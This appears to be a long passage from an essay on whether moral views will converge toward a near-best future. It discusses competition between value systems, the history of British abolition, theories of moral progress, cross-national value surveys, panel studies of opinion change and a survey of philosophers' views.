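Dai also argues that copying can fail between two sides that care only about outcomes. In his example, A values its own victory at 3, B's victory at 2, and a disaster in which both lose at 0. B values its own victory at 3 and everything else at 0. A moves first and can press a button that gives it a 60% chance of winning and otherwise causes the disaster. It can also surrender or pass the button to B, who then has the same options. If both pass, each has a 50% chance of winning.

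If A passes, B will press the button, because pressing gives B an expected 1.8 (60% of 3) and not pressing gives it 1.5 (50% of 3). A would then expect 1.2 (60% of 2). Pressing the button itself would give A 1.8, and surrendering gives it 2, so A surrenders and B wins for certain without either side taking a risk. If A had cared as little about B's victory as B cares about A's, it would have pressed the button and won 60% of the time. A gives up that chance because it considers disaster worse than defeat.

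Copying works best when one side's gain is always the other's loss. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argues in the replies that this condition would roughly hold for people who care mostly about long-run resources, if AI alignment has been solved. Dai objects that the possibility of war is enough to violate it, since only a reckless side can threaten mutual destruction. Threats would be rarer if all sides were equally vulnerable and could see each other's commitments, but a willingness to risk everything would still be an advantage.

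### Locusts

Carlsmith's most worrying example is a "locust-like" value system, whose holders want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. Suppose that burning a galaxy would let someone reach the next one 1% faster. A utilitarian and a paperclip maximiser would both refuse, because they need galaxies to build things with, but locusts would burn it. The others could not persuade the locusts to slow down, because locusts want to burn the galaxy and would be just as happy to keep an arms race going.

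Carlsmith admits that he has chosen a rival designed to beat everyone else. It would be very surprising if no possible value system had an advantage over good ones, and real competition may never produce this particular one. But he thinks the danger does not require perfect locusts. Those who value power or growth for its own sake may have a small advantage over others, and if so, selection would favour each step in that direction.

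The size of the loss depends heavily on whether space is easier to defend than to attack. A reader commenting on the published talk puts the chance that defence has the advantage at perhaps 80%. Distances are so great that whoever reaches a galaxy first might protect it with a small part of its resources, while an attacker would have to send far more. The reader therefore estimates that letting locusts compete freely would lose about 20% of the future's value on average.

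That estimate treats the outcome as nearly harmless when defence has the advantage. But locusts could also defend the galaxies they reached first, so if they reached half of them first, everyone else would lose that half. The reader admits that defence could take a lot of resources, because the most efficient structures in space may be too slow to dodge an attack. The same reader also gave about a 40% chance that someone could cause vacuum decay, a hypothetical process in which a small region of space collapses into a lower-energy state and the collapse spreads outward, destroying everything in its path. Easy defence would not help against that. If the two estimates are independent, there is only a 48% chance that defence has the advantage and nobody can cause vacuum decay.

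### What competition might preserve

A world of locusts might have some value. To compete across galaxies, they would probably need to build spaceships, solve new problems and keep becoming more intelligent. Carlsmith regards it as an open question whether every mind that can model itself and the world is conscious. If they all are, such a world would contain a great deal of consciousness. He is less hopeful about pleasure, and about beauty, since missiles are efficient but not especially beautiful. An endless contest between changing strategies might at least be more varied than a universe of identical paperclips.

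Some readers of the talk go further and expect competition to encourage empathy and cooperation. Human evolution partly supports this, because competing groups did develop affection, fairness and concern for others. But these traits developed mainly among people who needed each other or had similar power. Humans have treated most other animals very differently, and a civilization of powerful agents might treat weaker minds the same way.

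The argument is even weaker because a near-best future is a narrow target. Forethought compares Alice, who wants to own as many books as possible, with Bob, who buys books because being well-read is useful. Alice will own far more books. Likewise, agents that produce consciousness or knowledge only because it is useful will produce much less than agents that value it for its own sake, and they will give it whatever form is most useful. Competition could therefore lead to a future that has some value but misses most of what was possible.

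Carlsmith concludes that the best futures probably require a good deal of control over competition, at least to keep locust-like values from becoming powerful. A society might ban the creation of agents with such values, or limit the growth of armies, populations and space settlements. He finds this frightening because the power to enforce such limits could produce a tyranny, or a stagnant world that never learns anything new. One reader adds that strong government might be necessary even if space is easy to defend, because nobody could rescue the victims of a distant regime that filled its own galaxies with suffering.

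Control would also concentrate power, making it less likely that the minority with accurate moral views holds any. The trades described earlier work best when many groups hold power, which is also when competition is hardest to restrain. A narrower rule might avoid some of this conflict by letting groups with ordinary goals keep their resources and forbidding only the few kinds of agent that would destroy everyone else's. It would depend on identifying those agents before anyone needed to fight them.

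Even a peaceful civilization that fully controlled competition at home might meet aliens that had never restrained theirs. Carlsmith accepts that it would probably lose to them, but he guesses that life is so rare that no aliens are close enough to meet.

### Whether true moral views are also catchier

Moral views can spread without anyone becoming richer or conquering a galaxy, because people copy them from each other. Some spread more easily than others for reasons unrelated to whether they are true. A view that includes a duty to make converts will spread faster than one that doesn't. The Shakers, a Christian sect, required celibacy and have almost died out, but their decline isn't evidence about whether celibacy is wrong.

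A true view can lose even among people with good judgment if a false view is repeated often enough. Suppose half of a population holds the true view on some question and half holds a false one. People who hear both are twice as likely to accept the true view, but those who hold the false view repeat it three times as often as the others repeat theirs. The ratio of people with the true view to people with the false one then falls by a third each round, and after ten rounds fewer than 2% of the population hold the true view. If the false view were repeated only 1.5 times as often, the true view would win.

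Forethought worries about this mainly for factual beliefs, which people need to act well even if their moral views are right. At the extreme, an idea might convert most people who consider it and discourage them from ever reconsidering whether it is true.

Moral errors may last longer than factual ones because they don't always put a society at a competitive disadvantage. False beliefs about physics make a society's rockets explode, so its rivals overtake it, but a society that is wrong about whether its digital workers suffer can build rockets as good as anyone's, and perhaps more cheaply. Selection does punish some moral errors, since people who break every promise will find it hard to trade. Whether that pressure also explains the spread of liberal values in recent centuries is a historical question, and Carlsmith thinks a hundred years of evidence is too little to show which political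 systems are the most competitive. But the questions that matter most for a near-best future include what kinds of minds to create and what they should experience, and a civilization may get these wrong without losing power.

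## The historical record of moral change

In 1800 slavery was legal in most of the world, and no country was a democracy by modern standards. Today slavery is illegal in every country, and about half of all countries are democracies. If some force has improved moral views for centuries and is still doing so, it might eventually lead a surviving civilization to the right ones. That depends on what the force is and whether it can work in a very different world.

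The abolition of slavery is a good test, because reformers defeated a profitable industry and historians have studied closely how they did it.

### How Britain came to abolish slavery

Between 1791 and 1805, British ships carried 52% of the people shipped across the Atlantic as slaves. British colonies, which depended on slave labour, produced more than half of the world's sugar. The political scientists Kaufmann and Pape, in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999), point out that both shares were rising when Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807.

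Most Britons had thought slavery immoral since at least the middle of the eighteenth century, but hardly anyone acted against it before the 1780s. The plantations lay "beyond the line", in a distant region where Europeans expected looser moral standards. Wyman-McCarthy (2023) explains in *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future* that people who thought about the slave trade at all mostly regarded it as a fact that nobody could change.

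The Quakers, a small Protestant sect, were the first community to oppose slavery consistently. In a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, the historian Christopher Brown described how this happened. Some Quakers in the American colonies argued that slavery conflicted with their commitment to peace and humility. Quakers had no priesthood that could condemn such views as unorthodox. By the 1770s they had decided that slave owners could not remain members.

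Economic circumstances mattered as well as doctrine. In Pennsylvania and the other northern colonies, slaves were usually 5% or 10% of the population, so people could question slavery without threatening the whole economy. In Barbados, where the economy depended on slave-grown sugar, a few Quakers also objected, but no abolitionist tradition developed.

In 1787 campaigners founded a committee in London to end the slave trade. In 1791–92 their supporters sent Parliament 519 petitions with about 390,000 signatures, equal to nearly a fifth of all adult men. The House of Commons passed a bill in 1792, but the House of Lords shelved it. The French Revolution then frightened the government into resisting reform of every kind, and Parliament did not pass a full ban until 1807.

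A second campaign, to free the slaves already in British colonies, began in 1823. In 1833 it sent Parliament petitions with nearly 1.5 million signatures, almost twice the number of voters. Parliament abolished slavery but required the people it freed to keep working for their owners as "apprentices", until a third campaign ended this requirement in 1838.

The most committed campaigners were Dissenters, Protestants outside the Church of England. The three largest Dissenting groups made up about 3.5% of the adult population in 1807 and 6% by the mid-1830s. Their influence grew much faster than their numbers, because an 1832 reform gave many of them the vote. They then made up about a fifth of the electorate, which was usually more than the gap in votes between the two main parties.

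Kaufmann and Pape argue that a general concern for humanity can't explain why these people were willing to pay so much, since that concern had existed for decades without leading to action. Many Dissenters believed that God punished nations for their sins, and many people saw Britain's recent loss of its American colonies as such a punishment. Dissenters also saw slavery as part of a corrupt system that included the aristocracy and the established Church, which demanded tithes from them and kept them out of the universities. They had little respect for African cultures and wanted to turn freed slaves into pious Christians and obedient workers.

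Most Britons had accurate beliefs about slavery long before they were motivated to act, and a small minority supplied much of the motivation. Some of that motivation came from beliefs about divine punishment that many people now reject. The case resembles partial convergence, but the minority didn't get its way by moral trade. About thirty members of the Commons, nicknamed "the Saints", reliably opposed slavery. They would not compromise on it and agreed with each other on nothing else, so they had nothing to trade. Conservatives helped them because abolition let the party look responsive while giving up less than electoral reform would, and the opposing Whigs helped because it was the only reform they could get.

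Enslaved people also fought for their own freedom. In 1791 they began a revolution in what is now Haiti, then the richest slave colony in the Americas, and overthrew its rulers. After a revolt in Jamaica in 1831, militias led by planters killed hundreds of black people and burned chapels, which turned more of the British public against the planters.

### What it cost

Britain spent the next sixty years trying to stop other countries' slave trades too. Its navy patrolled the African coast, and its diplomats bribed and threatened foreign governments. About 5,000 British people died in the effort, many of them sailors who caught diseases off West Africa. Kaufmann and Pape estimate that the economic cost averaged 1.78% of national income a year from 1808 to 1867.

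| Source of loss | Share of national income |
|---|---|
| Naval, legal and diplomatic costs | 0.05% |
| Compensation to slave owners | 0.09% |
| Lost customs revenue | 0.08% |
| Slave trade, including supplies to traders | 0.55% |
| Reduced exports to West Africa | 0.17% |
| Reduced exports to the British West Indies | 0.54% |
| Shipping of sugar | 0.23% |
| Higher sugar prices in Britain | 0.24% |

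These entries add up to 1.95%. That differs from the published total by exactly the figure for exports to West Africa, perhaps because Kaufmann and Pape treat those exports as part of the slave trade.

Only the first two entries, which total 0.14%, are government spending. By comparison, rich countries gave an average of 0.23% of their national product between 1975 and 1996 in untied foreign aid, which the recipient need not spend on the donor's goods. Britain's campaign was uniquely expensive only if one counts the business it gave up, which requires estimating what the slave trade and slave-grown sugar would otherwise have earned. But that estimate would have to be several times too high for the campaign's cost to be ordinary.

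Many Britons knew that abolition would cost them money. In Sheffield, 769 cutlers petitioned against the slave trade in 1789 even though they expected to lose exports to Africa. From 1835 to 1846, import duties that protected sugar from the British colonies cost consumers at least £5 million a year. Parliament then began to remove this protection, and sugar production by slaves in Brazil and Cuba grew rapidly. By the late 1840s, traders were taking more than 78,000 people a year from West Africa, almost as many as at the peak in the 1780s. Britons kept paying for patrols against the slave trade while buying the sugar that sustained it.

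Parliament also considered giving up the patrols. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) describes a study by Gwee and Tan of votes on whether to end them, which found that members supported the patrols mainly because they opposed the slave trade on principle. Kaufmann and Pape put more weight on elections, because every government needed the Dissenters' support. Both may be right, since voters who opposed slavery would tend to elect politicians who did.

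### Whether abolition was a near accident

In *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), the historian Eric Williams argued that Britain gave up slavery because its sugar colonies were becoming less profitable and free-market ideas were spreading. Research in the 1970s showed that the Atlantic slave economy remained profitable well into the nineteenth century, though historians still take the influence of economic ideas seriously.

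Brown thinks abolition was "actually very unlikely". He told 80,000 Hours that he knows of no slaveholding society that simply decided it had had enough of slavery. In *Moral Capital* (2006), he argues that the American Revolution gave antislavery a political importance it had never had. Both sides in the war talked constantly about freedom, and defeat made Britons question how they ran their empire. Various groups then found the cause useful, including evangelicals who wanted to make piety fashionable and Quakers who wanted to strengthen their identity.

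In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill drew on Brown's work to argue that moral change depends on people's choices and that slavery might have lasted much longer. Wyman-McCarthy notes that Brown stresses how unusual the moment was, while MacAskill stresses what activists chose to do with it.

*What We Owe the Past*, a critique of the effective altruism movement that MacAskill helped to found, calls his understanding of history naive and uses his account of abolition as an example. In a passage reproduced in Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)*, MacAskill explains that he concentrates on the parts of the story that seem unexpected because he wants to know whether abolition was contingent. This selection is a problem because almost any history contains unexpected events, and a particular route to abolition can be very unlikely even if abolition by some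 route was probable.

Brown's own evidence supports both sides of this dispute. Methodist preachers came to oppose slavery partly because planters wouldn't let them preach to slaves, and he thinks this might have led to abolition without the Quakers. But most earlier resistance from outsiders had a narrower purpose. Islamic revivals in West Africa, for instance, tried to stop Christians from buying Muslims but did not oppose the enslavement of others. France ended slavery in its colonies in the 1790s and restored it in 1802, which shows that abolition could be reversed.

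Brown acknowledges that nobody can rerun the eighteenth century. Kelsey Piper, who reviewed MacAskill's book for Asterisk, thinks that without the abolitionists slavery could easily have lasted decades or even centuries longer. Such a delay would have been a catastrophe for the people who lived through it, but small compared with the whole future of a surviving civilization, unless lock-in happened before slavery ended.

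### Theories of moral progress

The philosopher Michael Huemer argues in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism* (2016) that moral progress is evidence for moral realism. He describes a long trend toward liberal values, which hold that people are moral equals, that they deserve respect, and that nobody should use violence or coercion against them without good reason. Europe's murder rate fell from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3 today. Governments stopped torturing suspected witches, women gained the vote, and empires gave up their colonies.

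Huemer thinks these changes can't be a coincidence, because they all fit one outlook, have gone in the same direction for centuries and have reached nearly every society. Genetic evolution is too slow to explain them, and nothing suggests that racists began having fewer children in the 1960s. A separate economic explanation for each change wouldn't explain why they all happened together. He concludes that people became more liberal because liberalism is correct.

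In his account, a few people at any time are slightly less biased than their neighbours and notice one of their society's mistakes. They argue for a small change, and the next generation starts from there, so no one has to see the whole truth. John Locke, for example, argued in the seventeenth century for tolerating other religions but not atheism, and later reformers extended the principle.

Abolition partly fits this account. The Quaker Benjamin Lay saw slavery in Barbados in the 1720s and spent years staging protests against it. The protests made other Quakers think him absurd, but they adopted his view decades later. However, Huemer expects reformers to win partly because they tend to hold influential positions, whereas the Dissenters were outsiders who chose conservative Anglicans as their public leaders. Even if moral insight had made most Britons think slavery wrong by 1750, it took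 a religious movement, a lost war and a close electoral balance to make them act.

Liberal values could also have spread together because of a shared cause unrelated to their truth. Hopster (2019), in *Explaining historical moral convergence*, suggests several, including similar economies and technologies, lessons from past disasters, and the need for distant societies to cooperate. The philosopher Nathan Cofnas thinks that self-interest explains the trend. Arvan (2021), in *From Rational Self-Interest to Liberalism*, replies that self-interest could still lead people to moral truths if, as some philosophers hold, morality itself is based on what rational self-interest requires.

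Peter Singer's *The Expanding Circle* (1981) also emphasises reasoning. He argues that humans evolved to care about their relatives and about people who might return a favour, but that people who defend their conduct to others must give reasons those others can accept, and these reasons apply to outsiders too. Once someone accepts that her own interests count no more than her neighbour's, it is hard to justify giving less weight to the interests of other tribes or other species.

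Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell doubt that reasoning is enough. In *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), they argue that humans evolved to become hostile to outsiders when they detect threats such as disease, violence or competition for food. Inclusive morality therefore tends to develop where people are prosperous and secure, and it can disappear if those conditions do, or if politicians convince people that outsiders are dangerous. This fits well with the years from 1793 to 1805, when fear of revolution stalled the campaign against the slave trade. But the movement to free the slaves grew strongest around 1830, during a depression with bad harvests and riots.

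The pragmatist philosopher Philip Kitcher thinks people invented ethics in order to live together. *The Ethical Project* (2011) argues that moral codes are tools for dealing with conflicts that arise when people fail to care enough about each other, and that a code improves when it does this better. In *Moral Progress* (2021), he proposes starting with the complaints of people who suffer under existing arrangements. On his view, a society can make progress by solving its problems without getting closer to any final moral truth. But a civilization could solve every problem that anyone complained about and still have no reason to aim for a near-best future.

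### What would happen when human labour loses its value

These theories appeal to different forces, and advanced AI could affect each of them differently.

If moral insight drove past moral progress, that progress should continue, perhaps faster with AI advice. Insight should also lead people to care about other beings even when no human gains from treating them better, so the treatment of animals is an important test of this explanation.

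The economic explanation fits abolition badly, since Britain gave up a profitable business, but it may fit democracy and women's rights better. Industrial economies need educated and cooperative workers, and societies that give people rights may become richer as a result. In surveys, values also tend to become more liberal as countries industrialise. Forethought points out that this trend need not continue once human labour is worth nothing, because respecting people's rights would no longer make a country richer. Nobody would gain much from forcing humans to work either, but digital minds, if they could suffer, might be in the position of slaves around 1800, as valuable workers owned by someone else.

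Conquest and pressure to conform explain much of the spread of abolition. Denmark decided in 1792 to end its slave trade, partly because its officials expected Britain and France to do the same and then put pressure on smaller countries. *In the Cause of Humanity* (2021), a history of humanitarian intervention, describes how governments later built a system of treaties against the slave trade and were prepared to enforce it with military force. In 1850 British warships entered Brazilian harbours and burned slave ships, and Brazil soon enforced its ban. Kaufmann and Pape credit direct British efforts with ending about 80% of the remaining trade. So the abolition of slavery in every country is much weaker evidence of independent moral insight than it seems.

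Forethought gives a similar example from the United States. The Mormon Church endorsed polygamy until 1890, when its president announced a divine revelation against it after years of federal pressure. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. If such pressure produced most of today's moral agreement, future agreement will depend on who has power. Forethought suggests that a Nazi victory in the Second World War, or a Soviet victory in the Cold War, could have made modern values much more authoritarian. Groups that no longer needed to trade with one another might also stop conforming.

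Self-advocacy probably played a larger role in winning modern rights than in British abolition. Workers, women and black Americans organised, went on strike and protested, and they had power partly because others needed their work. A strike is unlikely to put much pressure on anyone if machines can do the strikers' jobs. The strikers could still vote and persuade others, but they would depend more on the goodwill of those who control the machines.

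Probably all four forces contributed, and only insight would reliably keep leading people toward better values after such a change. Even that is uncertain, since people can know what is right and not do it.

### Judging the past by the values it produced

Forethought also raises a more basic objection. We judge past values by modern ones, which are themselves a product of that history, so it is no surprise that values seem to have improved. If history had gone differently, people would probably have approved of a different result. Blog of the APA (2021) makes the related point that nobody can call a change moral progress without a moral standard to judge it by.

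Huemer replies that the same argument would undermine science. Most people believe the Earth is 4.5 billion years old because they trust their society's experts, and in most societies trusting the experts would have led them to false beliefs. They can still know the Earth's age, because modern science has a reliable method. He thinks the gradual work of reformers makes moral beliefs reliable in a similar way. But no test exposes a bad moral theory the way an exploding rocket exposes bad physics.

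Huemer also argues that liberal values are unlikely to be mere products of bias, because we would expect evolution and culture to make people favour their own group, which is contrary to liberalism. This is some evidence that people reached liberal values by reasoning, but treating strangers equally is also useful to a society that trades with many of them.

A better reply is that people condemned slavery long before modern values existed. Brown notes that ancient writers such as Aristotle defended it, which suggests that others had doubts. Enslaved people in every period tried to escape, and they knew without a liberal education that slavery was bad for them. But a person can want to be free without thinking that nobody should be a slave. Brown describes West African princes who traded in slaves, were captured and shipped to the Americas, and went back to slave trading after they returned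 home.

The objection is therefore much weaker against the belief that slavery was wrong than against the belief that values have improved overall. A medieval monk might be persuaded that he had ignored the suffering of slaves. But he would probably regard the decline of religious devotion as a disaster, and in that judgment he would not be overlooking any fact.

### Where things have become worse

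Huemer finds it difficult to think of an issue on which attitudes have moved away from liberal values. But practices can get worse even if attitudes don't. Factory farming did not exist in 1900, and Forethought estimates that by 2025 factory farms were slaughtering more than 70 billion land animals a year. It also estimates that people kill about 200 million chickens a day, or nine a year for every person alive.

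Chickens raised for meat live about six weeks, so roughly 8 billion are alive at any time. If a chicken's suffering mattered only a hundredth as much as a person's, keeping that many in bad conditions would be as bad as keeping about 84 million people in them. Someone who thinks chickens don't suffer, or that their suffering doesn't matter, won't see this as regress.

Concern for animals has grown in the same period. The European Union banned the barest kind of battery cage for hens from 2012. MacAskill thinks most people already sense that factory farming is wrong and choose to ignore it. If so, the main problem is again motivation. Farms are as easy to ignore today as distant plantations were in the eighteenth century. The circle of moral concern that Singer describes may be expanding in people's beliefs, even as industry makes it cheaper to act against those beliefs.

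Imprisonment is another example. According to the National Research Council, state and federal prisons in the United States held about 200,000 people in 1973 and about 1.5 million in 2009. The Bureau of Justice Statistics counted about 1.25 million at the end of 2023, still around four times as many per resident as in 1973. Some people would defend part of this increase as a reasonable response to crime. Prisoners can describe what is happening to them, but nearly every state denies them the vote while they are in prison.

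Whether other changes count as progress depends more on one's moral theory. Total utilitarians may regard the shift to smaller families as an enormous loss of happy lives. Forethought calculates that the United States would now have more than a billion people if its birth rate had never fallen below four children per woman. Many others would count the freedom to have fewer children as one of the clearest examples of progress. People may also underestimate moral regress because defending the older view is often unpopular.

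### Beings that cannot protest

When people speak up for themselves, they tell others what is being done to them, and they can make it harder to continue. Chickens and people who do not exist yet can do neither. On views that value new happy lives, a civilization that stays small makes a terrible mistake, but the people it could have created will never exist to complain.

Digital minds raise a different problem because they could talk. Forethought suggests that developers might design them never to complain and to enjoy serving people, and that this might still be wrong. An enslaved person's account of slavery was powerful evidence because slave owners wanted to suppress it. If a company trains a mind to be content, the mind's statement that it is content is much weaker evidence, because the training would probably have produced that statement whether or not it was true. And if the mind really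 is content, people must decide whether its servitude is wrong without any complaint from it.

Others can speak for beings like these, as the Quakers did for slaves. But the abolitionists could also publish the testimony of former slaves, such as Olaudah Equiano's 1789 autobiography, and revolts made it harder for Parliament to ignore the slaves. Advocates for animals can at least point to injuries and signs of fear. Since 2016 Wales has had a commissioner who represents future generations in decisions on matters such as transport and the environment. Such an official can argue that people in the next century will want clean air, but has no similar way to find out how many people, or what kinds of minds, there should be.

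## Surveys of moral views across countries, generations and philosophers

If moral views are converging, people in different countries should give increasingly similar answers to the same moral questions. The best record of such answers is the World Values Survey, for which researchers have interviewed representative samples of adults in about a hundred countries since 1981.

### Wealth and liberal values

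The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel used the survey to place countries on two scales. One runs from traditional values, which stress religion, family ties and respect for authority, to secular-rational values, which give these less weight. The other runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, which favour equality, tolerance and having a say in public decisions. According to Forethought, countries tend to move toward secular-rational values as they industrialise, and toward self-expression values as their economies come to depend more on knowledge than on manufacturing.

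Inglehart's explanation was that security changes what people want. People who fear hunger or violence depend on their group and value obedience to it, while people who grow up safe are able to care more about personal freedom. Welzel added that people with these "emancipative" values then press for democracy. If this is right, poor countries should come to share the values of rich ones as they become rich.

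But the theory predicts more clearly that societies' values will move in the same direction than that they will become the same. In 2000 Inglehart and Wayne Baker reported, from surveys of 65 societies, that economic development had changed values a great deal but had not removed the influence of a Protestant, Catholic, Confucian or communist past.

### Moving the same way and drifting apart

Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, used the same survey to argue that countries' values are becoming less alike. They analysed answers from 406,185 people in the 76 countries that had taken part at least twice between 1981 and 2022. They chose 40 questions about values that were asked in all seven rounds, converted the answers to a scale from 0 to 1, and calculated each country's average. They then measured how far apart the countries' averages were in each round.

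The spread of country averages grew for 27 of the 40 questions, and it grew most for questions about individual freedom, such as whether divorce, abortion or suicide can be justified. Between the first and last rounds, the standard deviation rose by 141% for the acceptability of homosexuality, 94% for prostitution, 61% for euthanasia and 42% for the importance of teaching children obedience.

Inglehart's followers and Jackson and Medvedev can both be right, because societies can become more liberal on average while the gaps between them widen. In both Canada and Hong Kong, income per person rose from about $25,000 in 2000 to about $50,000 in 2020. Over the same period, acceptance of homosexuality on a 0–1 scale rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong, so the gap between them grew from 0.20 to 0.30.

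On some questions, countries moved in opposite directions. Between the first and most recent surveys, the share of people who named obedience as an important quality in a child fell from 39% to 18% in Australia and rose from 32% to 49% in Pakistan.

The average divergence was small. From one round to the next, a typical country's distance from the global median grew by about 0.003 on the 0–1 scale, or less than 0.02 over four decades. Jackson and Medvedev also checked 33 countries that took part in the 1990s, 2000s and 2010s, so that newcomers to the survey could not create a false trend. These countries grew further apart between the 1990s and the 2000s, but not measurably further after that.

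If some countries were simply ahead of others, we would expect the divergence between them to slow. Suppose that acceptance of some practice spreads through every country along the same S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as it nears 100%. Suppose also that the curve is 1/(1 + e<sup>−0.1t</sup>), with *t* in years, and that one country is twenty years behind another. When the leader is at 12%, the follower is at 2%, a gap of 10 points. Thirty years later the leader is at 73% and the follower at 27%, a gap of 46 points. After another thirty years they are at 98% and 88%, and the gap is 10 points again. Researchers who surveyed only the first thirty years would find strong divergence, even though the two countries were moving toward agreement.

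The survey evidence is only partly consistent with this. A delay in getting rich can't explain the lag, since Hong Kong and Canada grew rich over the same period. Acceptance of the most divergent values rose in Europe, Oceania and the Americas but stayed about level across Asia and Africa. Richer European countries had more distinctive values than poorer ones, but Jackson and Medvedev found no such link in Asia or Africa. They suggest that wealth may lead non-Western countries to affirm their own traditions, though they say researchers have yet to establish cause and effect. Hong Kong also passed from British to Chinese rule in 1997, which may have affected its values independently of wealth.

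Countries have become more similar to their neighbours in their values over the same period. In every round, wealth was the best predictor of which countries had similar values. But the link between geographical closeness and similar values strengthened, from a standardised coefficient of 0.16 in the first round, which covered only 11 countries in this analysis, to 0.35 in the last. If the trend continued, the world might end up with several regional moralities, each fairly uniform.

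Later work on other kinds of norm supports the idea of a shared direction. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (2025) surveyed 25,422 people in 90 societies about 150 norms of daily behaviour. It found that norms had generally loosened but still differed between societies. This does not contradict Jackson and Medvedev, because societies can all loosen their norms and still drift apart.

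Over these four decades, countries moved further apart on the moral questions where views changed fastest, even though trade, travel, schooling and mass communication all expanded greatly. This is the most important result on whether reflection brings people together. But people can become richer and better connected without reflecting more, and probably few of those interviewed had thought for long about euthanasia.

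### Changing minds and replacing generations

The World Values Survey interviews different people each time, so its results cannot show whether individuals changed their minds. Opinion in a country can also change because older people die and younger people with different views replace them. If most change happens that way, argument may influence adults less than the trends suggest.

The sociologists Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, compared the two possibilities using the General Social Survey, a long-running American study. Between 2006 and 2014, the survey interviewed three groups of adults three times each, over four years per group. Kiley and Vaisey examined 183 items, covering attitudes on race, free speech and gender roles, among other topics, as well as behaviour such as going to church.

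In their "active updating" model, a person's answer is her previous answer plus whatever has influenced her since, so any change lasts until something else moves her. In their "settled dispositions" model, each answer is her fixed tendency plus a temporary disturbance. If she answers 2 on a five-point scale and later answers 4 to the same question, the best prediction for her third answer is 4 under active updating and 3, the average, under settled dispositions.

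Kiley and Vaisey combined the models into one equation:

predicted third answer = α + β[φ × second answer + (1 − φ) × first answer].

φ measures how much more informative the second answer is than the first. If φ is 0.5, both are equally informative, as expected when dispositions are settled. The closer φ is to 1, the more evidence there is of lasting change. β measures how consistently people answer.

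The results favoured the view that people's dispositions are settled, with many exceptions. Most apparent change was temporary or due to measurement error. Lasting change was somewhat more common among younger adults, and more common in public behaviour and on high-profile issues than in private attitudes.

The method can understate how much people's views change. Random errors in their answers push φ toward 0.5, which makes views look more settled than they are. The constant α would also absorb any shift that moved the whole population the same distance in the same direction, so the model could miss the kind of change that a very persuasive moral argument might produce.

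Four years is also a short time to look for moral change. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) draws on six panels that followed people for much longer, and points to growing evidence that views change after major life events. A later preprint, *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, attributes much of the dispute to researchers asking whether people change rather than how much. It still describes the field as generally concluding that rates of lasting change in adulthood are low.

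Generational replacement alone can change a society's moral views quickly. Suppose adults live from 20 to 80, with equal numbers at every age, so a sixtieth are replaced each year. If 90% of new adults accept a practice, compared with 30% of those who die, acceptance rises by one percentage point a year without anyone changing their mind.

Some changes have been too fast for generational replacement to explain fully. Kiley and Vaisey mention that in 1972 more than 40% of American adults supported a law against interracial marriage, and that thirty years later so few did that the question was dropped from the survey. The simple model replaces about half of adults in thirty years. If nobody had changed their mind, nearly all of the 1972 supporters would have had to be in the older half of adults, and about 80% of that half would have had to support the law. It seems more likely that many adults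 changed their minds, or at least stopped admitting what they thought.

If moral views change mainly because younger generations replace older ones, a civilization whose members live much longer will change its views more slowly. With adult lives of 180 years, the same difference between generations would raise acceptance by only a third of a point a year. The views that spread would also depend heavily on whoever shapes the young, and their influence could as easily entrench a mistake as correct one.

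### Whether arguments from harm and fairness win

Pontus Strimling and colleagues give arguments a larger role in *The connection between moral positions and moral arguments drives opinion change* (2019). They start from the idea that liberals respond mostly to arguments about harm and fairness, while conservatives respond to these and also to arguments about loyalty, authority and purity. A position supported by arguments about harm and fairness can therefore win converts on both sides. They predicted that such positions would become more popular among both liberals and conservatives, and that the better these arguments supported a position, the faster it would spread. Both predictions held with high accuracy in 44 years of American polling on 74 moral issues.

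This need not conflict with Kiley and Vaisey's results. Arguments could mainly affect people who are still forming their views, and the country would then change as those people replaced their elders. It also suggests a mechanism behind the liberal trend that Huemer treats as evidence of moral truth.

The mechanism gives some support to the hope for convergence, because people with different outlooks share some standards of argument and move toward the positions those standards support. But the evidence comes from one country, and Jackson and Medvedev's results suggest that other countries may not follow the same path. People who agree that harm matters may also disagree about what counts as harm and who is harmed, as with abortion, where each side can accuse the other of harming someone. Arguments about harm and fairness give even less guidance on whether a civilization should create a trillion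 happy minds or none, since leaving them uncreated harms nobody who exists.

### Philosophers as a test of long reflection

Philosophers have spent years thinking about ethics, unlike most people who answer surveys, so their views offer a rough test of where longer reflection leads. In October and November 2020, David Bourget and David Chalmers invited 7,685 philosophers, mostly in English-speaking countries, to answer up to 100 questions, and 1,785 (23%) completed the survey. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers 2023) reports how many accepted or leaned toward each view. Respondents could choose more than one view, and those who chose none gave some other reply.

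| Question | Main answers |
|---|---|
| Which theory of ethics is right? | Virtue ethics 37%, deontology 32%, consequentialism 31% |
| What makes a life go well? | An objective list of goods 53%, satisfied desires 19%, pleasure or other experiences 13% |
| Are there moral truths? | Realism 62%, antirealism 26% |
| Do moral judgements motivate by their nature? | Internalism 41%, externalism 39% |
| Is it permissible to eat meat in ordinary circumstances? | Yes 48%, no 45% |
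| Would a person survive if a digital copy replaced her brain? | No 54%, yes 28% |
| Will some future AI systems be conscious? | Yes 39%, no 27% |

Virtue ethics bases morality on good character. An objective list contains things, such as knowledge and friendship, that are supposed to be good for people whether or not they want them.

Philosophers agree more on some practical questions. About 82% think abortion in the first three months is permissible, and 75% think capital punishment is impermissible. They are divided on the questions that matter most for a near-best future, including what makes a life good and which minds can have good lives. Three fifths believe in moral truths, but fewer than two fifths support any one theory of what those truths are.

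The disagreement looks larger when we consider several questions together. About 20% of respondents endorsed deontology alone, 21% consequentialism alone and 25% virtue ethics alone, so two respondents picked at random would choose the same single theory about 15% of the time. The figure for theories of well-being is about 28%. If the two questions were independent, a pair would match on both only about 4% of the time. Even people who agreed that some objective list was right could disagree about what belongs on it.

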